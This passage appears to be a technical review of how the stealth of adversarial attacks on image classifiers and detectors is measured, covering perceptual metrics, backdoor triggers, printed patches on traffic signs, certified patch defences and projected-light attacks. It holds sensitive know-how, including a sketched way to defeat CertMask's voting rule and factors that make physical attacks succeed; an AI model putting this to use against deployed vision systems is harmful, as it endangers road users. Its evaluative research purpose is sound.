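OPS has the best NIQE of the three and the worst score on every full-reference measure, though it is almost tied with MI-FGSM in LPIPS. It does better than MI-FGSM on both no-reference scores. An image can differ more from its original and still resemble an ordinary photograph in its fine detail, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Dai and colleagues describe visible artefacts in the OPS images, so an LPIPS of about 0.3 does not mean that a change is hidden.

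They also object to comparing attacks at a fixed budget. PGD looks covert at 16/255 partly because it succeeds only a third of the time. To succeed about half the time, MI-FGSM needs a budget of 22/255, while a newer attack, MDCSMEF, needs only 6/255. When success rates are matched this way, the stronger transfer attacks alter images less than the weaker ones on most measures. Matching success rates is a fairer way to compare how covert two attacks are than matching budgets, though a full report would give the whole curve of results as the budget varies.

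### Tuning an attack to the measure

An attacker who knows which measure a paper will report can optimise for it. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* compares three attacks on ImageNet, each of which succeeded at least 98% of the time. The two newer attacks each scored best on the measure they were designed around. PerC-AL, which minimises colour distance, had the lowest accumulated colour distance, at 91, but the highest low-frequency distortion, at 1.59. The paper's own attack, SSAH, avoids changing low frequencies and had a low-frequency distortion of only 0.06, but its colour distance was 124. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises L2, had the highest colour distance, at 153, and a low-frequency distortion between those of the other two.

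*DASH*, an attack that combines several older ones, uses SSIM in its objective and then reports SSIM as evidence that the result is imperceptible. A good score is weak evidence of covertness when the attack was optimised for that measure, although optimising a measure does not guarantee the best score on it. A variant with LPIPS in its objective scored slightly worse on LPIPS than the SSIM version did (0.0155 against 0.0139).

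Choosing settings can cause the same problem. Dai and colleagues' own method discourages pixel changes from reaching the budget limit. It lowered the LPIPS of MI-FGSM from 0.289 to 0.198, although the largest change generally stayed at 16/255. However, they chose the strength of this effect separately for each attack by maximising the quality measures on the same 1,000 photographs used for the results. The improvement is probably real, since it appears across most measures and budgets, but its reported size may be somewhat overstated.

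LPIPS is open to a more direct attack because it is a neural network. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes that maximized the score while moving no pixel value by more than 0.05, or about 13/255. Nearly all the images they tested, from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then scored above 0.5, a level they took from earlier work as clearly noticeable. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible but did not test this with people.

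R-LPIPS, a replacement for LPIPS, has weights trained on attacked images as well as clean ones. Both metrics were tested on how well they predicted people's choices between distorted images, where guessing would score 50%. Attacks lowered the accuracy of both, but R-LPIPS lost less. For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS scored 83.5% on clean images and 68.4% when one of the two candidates carried an attack of 8/255, while R-LPIPS scored 83.0% and 74.8%. For colour distortions, the attack reduced LPIPS from 65.5% to 51.7%, almost to chance, and R-LPIPS from 65.6% to 55.6%.

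Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit the size of attacks on classifiers. One attack limited to 0.5 in R-LPIPS reduced a hardened CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 4.3%, compared with 26.6% for the corresponding attack limited to 0.5 in LPIPS. This comparison is less convincing because the same images had scored much lower on R-LPIPS than on LPIPS in the earlier test, so a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS may have allowed larger changes.

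### Backdoor triggers and conflicting measures

The broadest comparison of stealth measures concerns backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model or its training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten such attacks on four image collections, with different shares of poisoned training data, for a total of 76 configurations.

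The study measured three kinds of evidence that an attack leaves behind. Input measures compare the image with and without the trigger, using metrics such as norms, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Feature measures show whether images with the trigger form a separate group in the model's internal representation. Parameter measures show whether the backdoor depends on a few unusually sensitive parts of the network.

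The input measures alone already disagree. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack and trigger | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, small patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Blend, faint overlaid image | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet, slight warping | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
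| Grond, optimised pattern | 87.6 | 1.62 | 0.035 | 30.7 | 0.934 | 0.0029 |

The BadNets patch is the smallest change by L1 and the largest by L-infinity. WaNet makes the smallest change by L2, PSNR and SSIM, and Grond makes the smallest by L-infinity and LPIPS. Tajalli and colleagues describe BadNets triggers as easy to spot by inspection, yet the patch has almost the same LPIPS as WaNet's warping, which was designed to be invisible. Relying on LPIPS for the whole image could make a conspicuous printed patch look subtle in the same way.

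Image size also affects the scores. Another attack, DFBA, uses a patch with a fixed number of pixels. Its L2 norm was about 3.0 both in CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, and in a set of images 80 pixels wide. Its PSNR rose from 25.3 to 33.1 in the larger images because the same squared error was spread over more than six times as many pixels. Photographing a real patch from further away would raise PSNR similarly, even though the patch itself would be no less noticeable.

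Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations to see whether the measures agree on which attacks are stealthier. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the attacks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.69 between pairs of input measures, −0.09 between input and feature measures, and −0.28 between input and parameter measures. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, left the smallest traces by the input measures but relatively large ones by the other two kinds, and no attack left the smallest traces by all three.

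Even 0.69 slightly overstates the agreement, because it includes pairs such as MSE and PSNR that must always agree. The 76 configurations are also not independent, since many share a trigger. Some attacks may have left few traces because they failed, but when Tajalli and colleagues excluded attacks that succeeded less than 60% of the time, the attack with the smallest traces of each kind stayed the same.

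For physical attacks on an untampered model, the input results are the most relevant. The feature and parameter results matter mainly as a warning that "stealthy" can mean hidden from a person looking at an image or from an engineer inspecting a model. Tajalli and colleagues recommend that researchers specify which they mean. They also advise against relying on a single score, partly because attackers can optimise against any fixed set of measures.

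### Using the measures on real scenes

Full-reference measures usually assume that one of the two images is a pristine original, as Wang and Bovik note in *Mean Squared Error* (2009). Photographs taken before and after a physical attack do not fit this assumption, because noise, daylight and the camera can make them differ even without an attack.

These harmless changes affect each measure differently. Suppose someone photographs a plain mid-grey wall twice, with no attack on it and sensor noise of 2/255 in each picture. The PSNR between the photographs is about 39, better than for any attack in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. SSIM is only about 0.88, lower than for the BadNets patch, because the two random noise patterns do not match. If the pictures instead have no noise but a cloud lowers every pixel from 0.5 to 0.45 in the second, SSIM is about 0.99 and PSNR falls to 26.0, worse than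 for PGD at 16/255. The CIEDE2000 difference is then about 5 at every pixel, which counts as visible at a glance.

A small camera movement can matter even more. If a fence appears as alternating dark and light stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting the image by one pixel swaps the stripes and lowers SSIM from 1 to nearly −1. LPIPS is less sensitive to such shifts, but they still affect it. In the earlier example, a harmless two-pixel crop scored higher than an attack. CIEDE2000 also requires the researcher to know which real colour each pixel value stands for, and a camera's automatic white balance can change this from one photograph to the next.

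Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping the camera and its settings fixed, as laboratory studies of projected light can do, and by reporting a baseline for the unattacked scene. They can also insert the patch into a photograph digitally, which provides an exact reference, but the result is for a simulated attack without the effects of printing, daylight or the camera.

No-reference scores don't need a matching photograph, but they measure image quality rather than how visible an attack is. NIQE, for example, could rate a sharp photograph of a stop sign with a garish sticker above a blurred photograph of the clean sign at dusk. Dai and colleagues report nine measures, but acknowledge that none is the same as human perception and that they did not test whether their results hold after printing and photography.

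## Measuring printed patches by area

Researchers mostly measure printed patches by area. Under the usual rules, the attacker chooses one region of the image and can give every pixel inside it any value, but cannot change anything outside it. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to the first patch attack, which confined the change to a small part of the image but did not limit its strength.

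Write x for the original image, x′ for an image that the attacker has filled in freely, and r for a grid with a 0 at every pixel inside the chosen region and a 1 everywhere else. The patched image is then

r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. The budget is the share of zeros in r. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a budget of 2% allows a square about 32 pixels wide. This is an L0 limit with the extra condition that the changed pixels form one block. It suits printed attacks because anyone with a ruler can keep a sticker to a given size.

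### Share of the image, share of the object, and centimetres

Papers state the size of a patch as a share of the image, as a share of the object it is attached to, or in centimetres. Suppose a sticker 20 cm square is on a sign 75 cm square. The sticker covers 400 of the sign's 5,625 square centimetres, or 7.1%. A camera faces the sign and takes square pictures 1,000 pixels wide. The width of its view equals its distance from the sign, so the view is 4 metres wide at 4 metres and 8 metres wide at 8 metres.

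| Distance | Sticker's width in the image | Share of the image | Share of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 100 pixels | 1% | 7.1% |
| 4 m | 50 pixels | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| 8 m | 25 pixels | 0.06% | 7.1% |
| 16 m | 12.5 pixels | 0.016% | 7.1% |

Each time the distance to the camera doubles, the sticker's width and height in the image halve, so its share of the image falls to a quarter. Small changes in distance also matter when the camera is close. Leonenkova and colleagues filmed their printed patches from 22, 25 and 28 centimetres, and a patch's share of the frame is 38% smaller at 28 centimetres than at 22.

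The most useful denominator depends on what the model receives. A detector, which finds objects in a whole street scene, receives the full frame. A traffic-sign classifier often receives only a crop around the sign, and if the sign fills the crop, the sticker covers 7.1% of it at every distance. At 4 metres, the sticker is therefore well within a budget of 2% of the frame but far exceeds 2% of the crop. To cover no more than 2% of the sign, it could be at most 10.6 cm wide.

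Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, used two of these scales to size the printed patches they tested. Patches placed anywhere in the scene were 10% to 30% of the image's width. The cameras recorded widescreen video, so a square patch at 25% of the width covers about 11% of the area. Patches attached to an object were measured in centimetres, from 4 by 4 up to 16 by 16. The smallest patch that clearly reduced the detector's confidence was 11 cm wide for a tennis racket and 7 cm for the other objects. A size in centimetres is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the object.

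### Proving that no patch of a given size can work

Measuring patches by area lets researchers prove that a defence withstands every patch up to a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by hiding parts of the image behind black squares, called masks. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks overlap enough that any patch up to the stated size lies entirely under at least one.

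If each mask is m pixels wide and starts s pixels after the previous one, the masks can hide any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, a six-by-six grid needs masks 64 pixels wide, with starting points up to 33 pixels apart. Each mask hides about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

The defence then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
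2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, the defence returns the majority label.

Researchers certify a test image by checking that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, which makes 666 combinations for 36 masks. If every label is correct, no patch up to the stated size can make the defence return a wrong label for that image.

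The proof relies on the patched and clean images being identical once a mask M hides the patch. The classifier gives the correct label under M, alone or combined with any second mask.

- The labels in the first round cannot all agree on a wrong answer, because the label under M is correct.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because M is one of the second masks and the label becomes correct when it is added.
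- If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round under M. If it is in the majority, the defence returns it after every minority label has failed.

None of these steps depends on the colours or pattern of the patch, so the guarantee covers designs that nobody has tried. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch placed anywhere in the image and covering 2% of the pixels. The defence labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly.

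### Results since PatchCleanser

Later work has raised the certified share, but the guarantees are not all equally strong. These are results for the same 2% setting on ImageNet:

| Defence | What it is meant to guarantee | Clean images labelled correctly | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Correct label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout (2023) | Correct label | 82.4% | 64.9% |
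| CertMask (2025) | Correct label | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| HiCert (2025) | Correct label or an alarm | 82.5% | 82.0% |

MSGreedyCutout trains the classifier on partly hidden images. Its figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports the highest certified accuracy for a defence that always returns a label. CertMask uses one round of masks instead of two and arranges them so that each possible patch is hidden by six masks. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

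*CertMask* proves that its masks cover every possible patch often enough, but not that its voting rule always finds the correct label. Suppose an attacker designs a patch that leaves one extra masked image correctly labelled and gives all the others the same wrong label. The correct label then appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times and the defence returns the wrong majority label. A guarantee has to cover attackers who know the rule, so the 75.5% is less well established than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

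*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes HiCert, a defence that only has to raise an alarm when a patch causes a wrong label. It raises the alarm if any mask changes the label or leaves the classifier unsure. One setting certified 82.0% of images but raised false alarms on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A less cautious setting certified 77.9% and cut false alarms to 25.6%. A certified percentage for this kind of defence therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

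Another way to relax the guarantee is to require only that the correct label stays among the model's top few answers. By this standard, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, retained up to 57.3% certified accuracy against patches 96 pixels wide, or about 18% of the image, a size at which an older defence certified nothing. Jacob and Xiang (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, extend certification to images with several labels, such as a street with both a car and a bicycle, by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no decision.

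Most of these certificates apply to clean test images with known labels, but a camera in use may photograph a scene that already contains a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking defences cannot certify such an image if the patch has changed the label the undefended model assigns. Their defence uses up to four masks at once. Among ImageNet images that a patch had caused the undefended model to misclassify, it certified the correct label for 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32 pixels wide.

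### Area is not quite the limit

Papers state these budgets as percentages, but the proofs depend on whether a patch fits under a mask. A certificate for a 32-pixel square doesn't cover a strip of 8 by 100 pixels, even though the strip has a smaller area. Similarly, the 20 cm square sticker turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square about 28 cm wide to enclose it, which takes up 14% of the sign instead of 7%. Xiang and colleagues therefore analysed other rectangles separately from their main results.

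The number of patches also matters. The results in *MRCert* imply that about 39% of ImageNet images can be certified against two patches 16 pixels wide. An earlier defence built on the same kind of model certified 53% against a single patch 32 pixels wide, which covers twice the area of the two smaller patches combined. Neither of the two earlier defences in the comparison could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

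### Benchmarks and tests with printed patches

Certification covers every position in the image, but it assumes the patch replaces pixels perfectly. Benchmarks for physical attacks instead approximate what happens to a patch in a real scene. *REAP* (Hingun, 2022) places a digital patch on each of more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs and adjusts it to the sign's position, angle and lighting. Attacks appeared less dangerous under these conditions than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success in the more realistic ones.

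A patch's position can matter even when its size is fixed. Labarbarie and colleagues optimised patches of 100 by 100 pixels for the top-left corner of 416-by-416-pixel photographs, so each covered about 6% of the picture. They then measured how well YOLOv2, an object detector, found people elsewhere in the photograph. One patch lowered the detector's average precision, a score out of 100%, from 76.1% to 59.5%. In the opposite corner, on a different set of photographs, it lowered the score only from 80.0% to 75.9%. The patch lost about three quarters of its effect without any change in area. Against a copy of the detector with different learned weights, it lowered the score by less than one point.

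The scoring method can matter even more. A second attack lowered average precision to 10.6%, but only to 74.4% when Labarbarie and colleagues ignored people that the detector falsely reported on the patch. Most of the drop came from these false detections, and the detector still found most of the real people.

Schack and colleagues printed patches on ordinary paper and filmed them in a room with a few household objects and a picture of a person. They used the detector YOLOv3 and compared each physical test with a digital imitation of it. These results are for a patch that was meant to hide objects from anywhere in the scene:

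- **Size:** enlarging the patch from 12% to 30% of the image made it much more effective.
- **Distance from the object:** in a digital test, the patch stopped hiding the tennis racket when the gap between them reached about 400 pixels.
- **Angle:** the patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when turned more than about 20 degrees like a steering wheel.
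- **Brightness:** with the camera's exposure fixed, the printed patch stopped working once the picture was overexposed. The digital patch worked at every brightness tested.
- **Colour of the light:** under a coloured lamp, the detector scored 0.40 out of 1 with the printed patch in view. In the digital imitation it scored only 0.14, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger.

The experiment used one room and one main patch, so the exact limits may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that changing between dim and bright light can eliminate a printed patch's effect, even though its area stays the same. To compare two printed attacks, readers therefore need the distance, angle, lighting and camera settings as well as the size and success rate.

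### Contrast, meaning and setting

The same area can matter more on one object than on another, depending on what it hides. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to pictures of German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A mask near the edge of the picture caused errors on about 3% of images, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The central masks can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, which are all that distinguish the signs for 30, 50 and 80. With one of the classifiers, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

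Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on masked signs, which raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The low original figures reflect how little the defence could guarantee and don't measure how often attacks succeed. Their optimised digital patches, placed at random positions, reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 76.6%.

Like any L0 limit, area also leaves out contrast. It leaves out the setting too, though a band sticker may look ordinary on a lamp post covered in stickers and strange on a clean stop sign. Both contrast and setting could affect whether a passer-by notices the patch.

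Some researchers use small area as evidence that a patch is hard to see. In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) attacked systems that estimate how many people are in a photograph, changing less than 6% of the pixels. They argue that norm limits exist to keep changes imperceptible, and that a small patch can do the same. They show patches 20 and 40 pixels wide that are hard to find in a dense crowd. The crowd probably helps as much as the size does, since the same patches would be much easier to find on a bare wall.

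One reply to these criticisms is that area was meant to limit the attacker's power, not to measure visibility. This is a good argument for area budgets in certification. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence and can choose any pattern and position for the patch. They compare the assumed patch size to the norm limit in other defences. Ignoring contrast is an advantage here, because a proof that covers every pattern also covers faint and ordinary-looking ones.

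The reply doesn't justify treating a small area as evidence of covertness, or 2% as a realistic limit on attackers. Researchers commonly test 1%, 2% and 3% on ImageNet because earlier papers did, and nothing prevents someone from printing a larger sticker. Even as a measure of power, area works best when a proof covers every pattern and position. The effect of a particular printed patch also depends on other factors, including position, as Labarbarie and colleagues showed by moving a patch between corners.

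## Measuring projected light in laboratory experiments

Area is a poor measure of projected light because a projector can cover a whole object at once and its pattern may have no clear edge. Researchers instead compare photographs of the object with and without the attack pattern. The result depends on the projector, surface, room and camera as well as the pattern.

### From the projector to the photograph

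Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, model what happens to the light along the way. Their attack, OPAD, uses this equation for each point on the object:

g = V M(f) + b

- f is the colour that the computer sends to the projector, as three numbers from 0 to 1 for red, green and blue.
- M is the projector's response, which turns each number into an amount of light. Half the number usually gives much less than half the light.
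- V is a three-by-three grid of numbers for how the surface and the camera mix the projected colours. One of them, for example, is how much the projected blue raises the camera's green value.
- b is the background light that the camera records from that point.
- g is the colour in the photograph.

M is the same across the whole picture, while V and b vary from point to point.

OPAD starts from a uniform pattern f₀ and adds a change δ to it. In a test on a real stop sign, the uniform pattern had a value of 140 out of 255. A projector can't take light away from a scene, but it can dim its own uniform light, so δ can be positive or negative.

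The attack has a different size at each stage:

- **In the computer's file:** δ
- **Leaving the projector:** M(f₀ + δ) − M(f₀)
- **In the photograph:** V[M(f₀ + δ) − M(f₀)]

The background light b cancels out in the last expression, so under this equation the pattern changes the pixel values by the same amount in a dark room and a bright one. But most cameras compress bright values when they store a picture, and no camera can record a value above its maximum. The simulation in *VIPA* includes both effects, so the background light no longer cancels.

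A simplified example with one colour shows how much this matters. Suppose the attack raises the projector's input from 140 to 160 out of 255, and the projector and camera follow a typical curve with an exponent of 2.2. The pale surface reflects 60% of the light and the dark one 6%. Background light is a tenth of the projector's full output in the dim room and equal to it in the bright room.

| Surface | Room | Change in projector input | Change in pixel value | Increase in light from the surface |
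|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | Dim | 20 | 13.6 | 25% |
| Pale | Bright | 20 | 7.2 | 7% |
| Dark | Dim | 20 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Dark | Bright | 20 | 2.5 | 7% |

The same pattern can change the pixel values by 2.5 to 13.6 steps. Moving it from the pale surface to the dark one cuts the pixel difference by about 65%, but the percentage increase in light stays the same. People respond more to relative differences in light than to absolute ones, so the pixel values exaggerate how much harder the pattern is to see on the dark surface.

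The size of the pattern in the file is also a poor predictor of whether the attack will work. Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake a book for each of 15 other things. Their method, OPAD, which models how each point on the surface changes the colours, succeeded for 10 of them. An earlier method that applies a single colour correction to the whole scene succeeded for 3 with the same search settings.

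### What a surface allows

A projector cannot produce every colour on every surface. Its possible inputs for one point form a cube, with red, green and blue each ranging from 0 to 1. M and V turn this cube into a slanted box containing all the colours the camera could record at that point. OPAD searches for a pattern whose colours stay inside these boxes and whose total change to the photograph stays below a limit. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues ignored the boxes, the resulting pattern required colours that the projector could not create on a cardigan.

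The box is large for rough materials such as fabric, but small for shiny objects and for surfaces that already give values near the camera's maximum, such as the red of a bright red shirt. The team tested this with 64 attacks on four objects, with each attack meant to produce a particular wrong label. All 16 attacks on the cardigan succeeded, compared with 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The choice of norm made almost no difference, with 16 successes out of 32 for L2 and 15 out of 32 for L-infinity. Four objects are too few to separate the effect of the material from other differences, such as how easily the classifier confuses each object with the target labels.

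Gnanasambandam and colleagues also ask whether OPAD can be unnoticeable, and write that "the short answer is no." In a digital attack, the smallest change that works depends on how close the image is to the classifier's boundary between two labels. With a projector, it also depends on how much the projector's response, the surface and the blur weaken the pattern. If the surface allows only a narrow range of colours, the attacker has to make the pattern stronger.

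This is a good argument that optics set a minimum strength, but not that people can always see a pattern of that strength, because visibility also depends on the observer, the distance and the lighting. The geometric analysis behind it assumes a simple linear classifier, and the evidence for visibility is the team's judgement of photographs. In one test they made a classifier label a book as a comic book or a pretzel, and described the patterns as "not too strong but still visible".

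In that test, the team varied a setting called α from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that the comic book needed a lower value than the pretzel. These strengths are hard to interpret because the team's equations define α as the limit on the change in the photograph, but their list of experiments gives it as the size of each step in the search.

They also report average L2 distances of 2.1 to 6.9 out of 255 for their example photographs, including 3.6 for the book. These are smaller than the digital noise of 8/255 in the earlier examples, although the team could see the pattern on the book. It may have been visible because they designed it in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and people generally see coarse patterns more easily than fine grain. An average can also hide stronger changes in part of the picture.

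Camera settings also change the result. Gnanasambandam and colleagues designed an attack on a stop sign for a camera sensitivity of ISO 800. It still worked when they photographed the sign at settings from 200 to 1600, but failed at 3200, where many pixels reached their maximum value. A pixel at its maximum both before and after the attack shows no change. An overexposed photograph can therefore show only a small pixel difference for a strong pattern, even though a person beside the camera sees the same light whatever the setting.

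### SPAA and a visible square

Some researchers have tried to hide projected patterns and have measured their success in several ways. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, tested their attack on 13 arrangements of objects. For each arrangement, they trained a neural network to predict how the camera would record any projected pattern, and used the network to search for an attack. They then projected the result onto the real objects and photographed them.

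They compared SPAA with two other methods. One designs a digital attack, then calculates a projector pattern to reproduce it. The other is an earlier attack that changes a single projector pixel, which they enlarged to a 41-by-41 square because one pixel was too weak. The table gives the results for Inception v3, one of three classifiers. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted one succeeds with any wrong label.

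| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | L2 | L-infinity | CIEDE2000 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 41.5% | 84.6% | 6.27 | 5.10 | 2.59 | 0.937 |
| SPAA, threshold 11 | 76.9% | 100% | 11.19 | 9.16 | 4.39 | 0.843 |
| Digital attack, then projection | 20.0% | 84.6% | 7.43 | 6.01 | 2.69 | 0.949 |
| Projected square | 0% | 15.4% | 8.39 | 6.55 | 2.46 | 0.973 |

At threshold 5, SPAA is smaller than the square in L2 and L-infinity. Huang and Ling cite these two norms when they claim that SPAA is stealthier, and they add that the square leaves a strong pattern in the photographs. They are probably right, but they did not test the claim with observers, and the square does better at this threshold on their other two measures, CIEDE2000 and SSIM.

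The square probably has a high SSIM because it is small, covering 41² of the 256² projector pixels, or 2.6% of the projected picture. If SSIM were zero throughout the square and 1 everywhere else, the average would be 0.974, almost exactly the reported figure. This assumes the projected picture roughly fills the photograph.

The CIEDE2000 result is harder to explain. For the square alone to produce an average of 2.46, it would have to change the colours beneath it by about 96 units, nearly the difference between black and white. Much of the average therefore probably came from other sources, such as light reflected off the objects or a drift in brightness between photographs. The same sources may have contributed to SPAA's 2.59. Comparing two photographs taken under the same uniform light would show how much they contributed.

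The square is also a weak benchmark for covertness because it fooled Inception v3 in only 2 of the 13 arrangements and never produced a chosen label.

SPAA's threshold is a target minimum for the size of the simulated change, not a maximum like a perturbation budget. The search strengthens the pattern whenever the change is below the threshold or the classifier is not confident enough in the wrong label, and otherwise weakens it. This minimum is meant to ensure that the attack still works when moved from simulation to the real scene. Raising the threshold from 5 to 11 increased targeted success from 42% to 77% and the average colour difference from 2.59 to 4.39.

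In a supplement, Huang and Ling changed the measure that the search tried to keep small. These are averages for all three classifiers:

| Threshold | Measure in the search | Targeted success | L2 | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | L2 | 61.3% | 6.40 | 2.70 |
| 5 | CIEDE2000 | 45.6% | 6.08 | 2.33 |
| 11 | L2 | 89.7% | 11.52 | 4.65 |
| 11 | CIEDE2000 | 90.0% | 11.35 | 4.03 |

At threshold 5, using CIEDE2000 in the search reduced the colour difference by 14%, but the attack succeeded much less often. At threshold 11, it reduced the colour difference by 13% without lowering the success rate. At both thresholds, the search that minimised L2 in simulation produced the larger L2 in the real photographs, so simulated sizes cannot replace measured ones.

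### Norms that are probably averages

The norms in the SPAA table are not consistent with standard pixel norms. L-infinity is normally the largest change to any value in the image, but the conspicuous square has an L-infinity of only 6.55 out of 255. Modest sensor noise alone produced a maximum difference of about 13 between the two photographs of an untouched scene in the earlier example.

*VIPA* allows a stricter check because it also reports PSNR, from which a reader can calculate the root-mean-square error. In its untargeted tests, the SPAA attack at threshold 6 had a PSNR of 37.50 decibels:

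root-mean-square error = 255 / 10^(37.50/20) ≈ 3.40

The reported L-infinity was 3.28. *VIPA* describes L-infinity as the maximum pixel deviation, but 3.28 cannot be a true maximum because the largest of a set of changes can't be smaller than their root mean square. The gap is wider for an envelope, one of the test objects, with a root-mean-square error of about 4.30 and an L-infinity of 3.99. Averaging over many photographs is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because if the PSNR is the mean of separate scores for each photograph, the error calculated from it is at or below the true average error.

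For the VIPA attack, a PSNR of 39.95 implies a root-mean-square error of 2.56, while the reported L-infinity is 2.66. A real maximum would be this close to the root-mean-square error only if almost every value in the photograph changed by the same amount.

Both groups most likely calculate a norm for the three colour values of each pixel and then average it over all the pixels. "L-infinity" would then be the average of each pixel's largest colour change. The SPAA figures fit this reading, because the L2 norm of three values must be between 1 and 1.73 times their L-infinity norm, and the ratios in the first SPAA table run from 1.22 to 1.28. For standard norms of a whole photograph, the ratio would usually be in the tens or hundreds. This is an inference, since Huang and Ling don't give a formula for their reported norms.

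The averaging can reverse a comparison. These are the three changes to the 224-pixel photograph from the earlier example, measured both ways on the 0–255 scale:

| Change | Standard L-infinity | Averaged L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 everywhere | 8 | 8 |
| 50 by 50 patch, changed by 0.5 | 127.5 | 6.4 |
| Brightening of 20/255 everywhere | 20 | 20 |

The patch is the largest change by the standard norm but the smallest by the averaged one. A projector attack with a reported L-infinity of 5 may therefore contain changes far above the digital budget of 8/255. Averaged figures are still useful for comparing attacks within one experiment, as long as readers know they describe the typical pixel and not the most altered one.

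### Several cameras and classifiers

Huang and Ling kept the camera in one place. Later researchers moved it, because a pattern that works from one position may fail from another. *CAPAA* used ten objects and seven camera settings, including turns of up to 30 degrees and changes in focal length. *VIPA* used five scenes, with 20 test views of each, and three classifiers, which gave 300 results for each attack at each threshold.

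The table gives VIPA's results. The three visual measures come from the untargeted tests at thresholds 4, 5 and 6, and the success rates are averages over the same thresholds.

| Attack | CIEDE2000 | PSNR | SSIM | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 1.58–1.94 | 37.5–39.7 | 0.956–0.969 | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 1.64 | 39.1–39.2 | 0.968–0.969 | 56.9% | 18.8% |
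| VIPA | 1.58–1.59 | 39.9–40.0 | 0.973 | 74.9% | 32.0% |

At threshold 4, VIPA and SPAA had the same average colour difference, 1.58, but VIPA fooled the classifiers in 71% of untargeted tests and SPAA in 58%. VIPA used one pattern against all three classifiers, while SPAA had the advantage of a separate pattern for each.

The evidence that VIPA is harder to see than CAPAA is much weaker. VIPA's colour difference was only 0.06 lower, and no observers judged the scenes. An average colour difference near 1.6 does not establish how visible the projections are, because the usual CIEDE2000 thresholds don't apply to a whole photograph.

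Part of the measured difference may come from sensor noise rather than the attack. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/255 in each photograph would give a PSNR of 40 even with no attack. The real noise may have been lower, but *VIPA*'s comparison has no row for two photographs of the unattacked scene.

The same attacks also had different scores in the two papers. SPAA's average colour difference ranged from 2.25 to 4.63 in *CAPAA*, depending on the threshold, and from 1.58 to 1.94 in *VIPA*. The CAPAA attack succeeded in 82% of the untargeted tests in its own paper but 57% of those in *VIPA*. The papers used different scenes, cameras, thresholds and classifiers, so these differences do not mean that either result is wrong. But a reader cannot conclude that VIPA is less visible than CAPAA by comparing VIPA's colour difference of 1.6 with the 2.1 originally reported for CAPAA.

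The object alone can have a large effect on the measured colour difference. At its lowest threshold, CAPAA averaged a colour difference of 2.10 across the ten objects and 3.75 in a separate test on a teddy bear, which also included a fourth classifier.

*CAPAA* usefully combines size and success. It counts a photograph as a success only if the classifier was wrong and the average CIEDE2000 difference was no more than a limit h. It then plots the share of successes as h rises. An attack that works only in its most altered photographs therefore has a low success rate until h is large.

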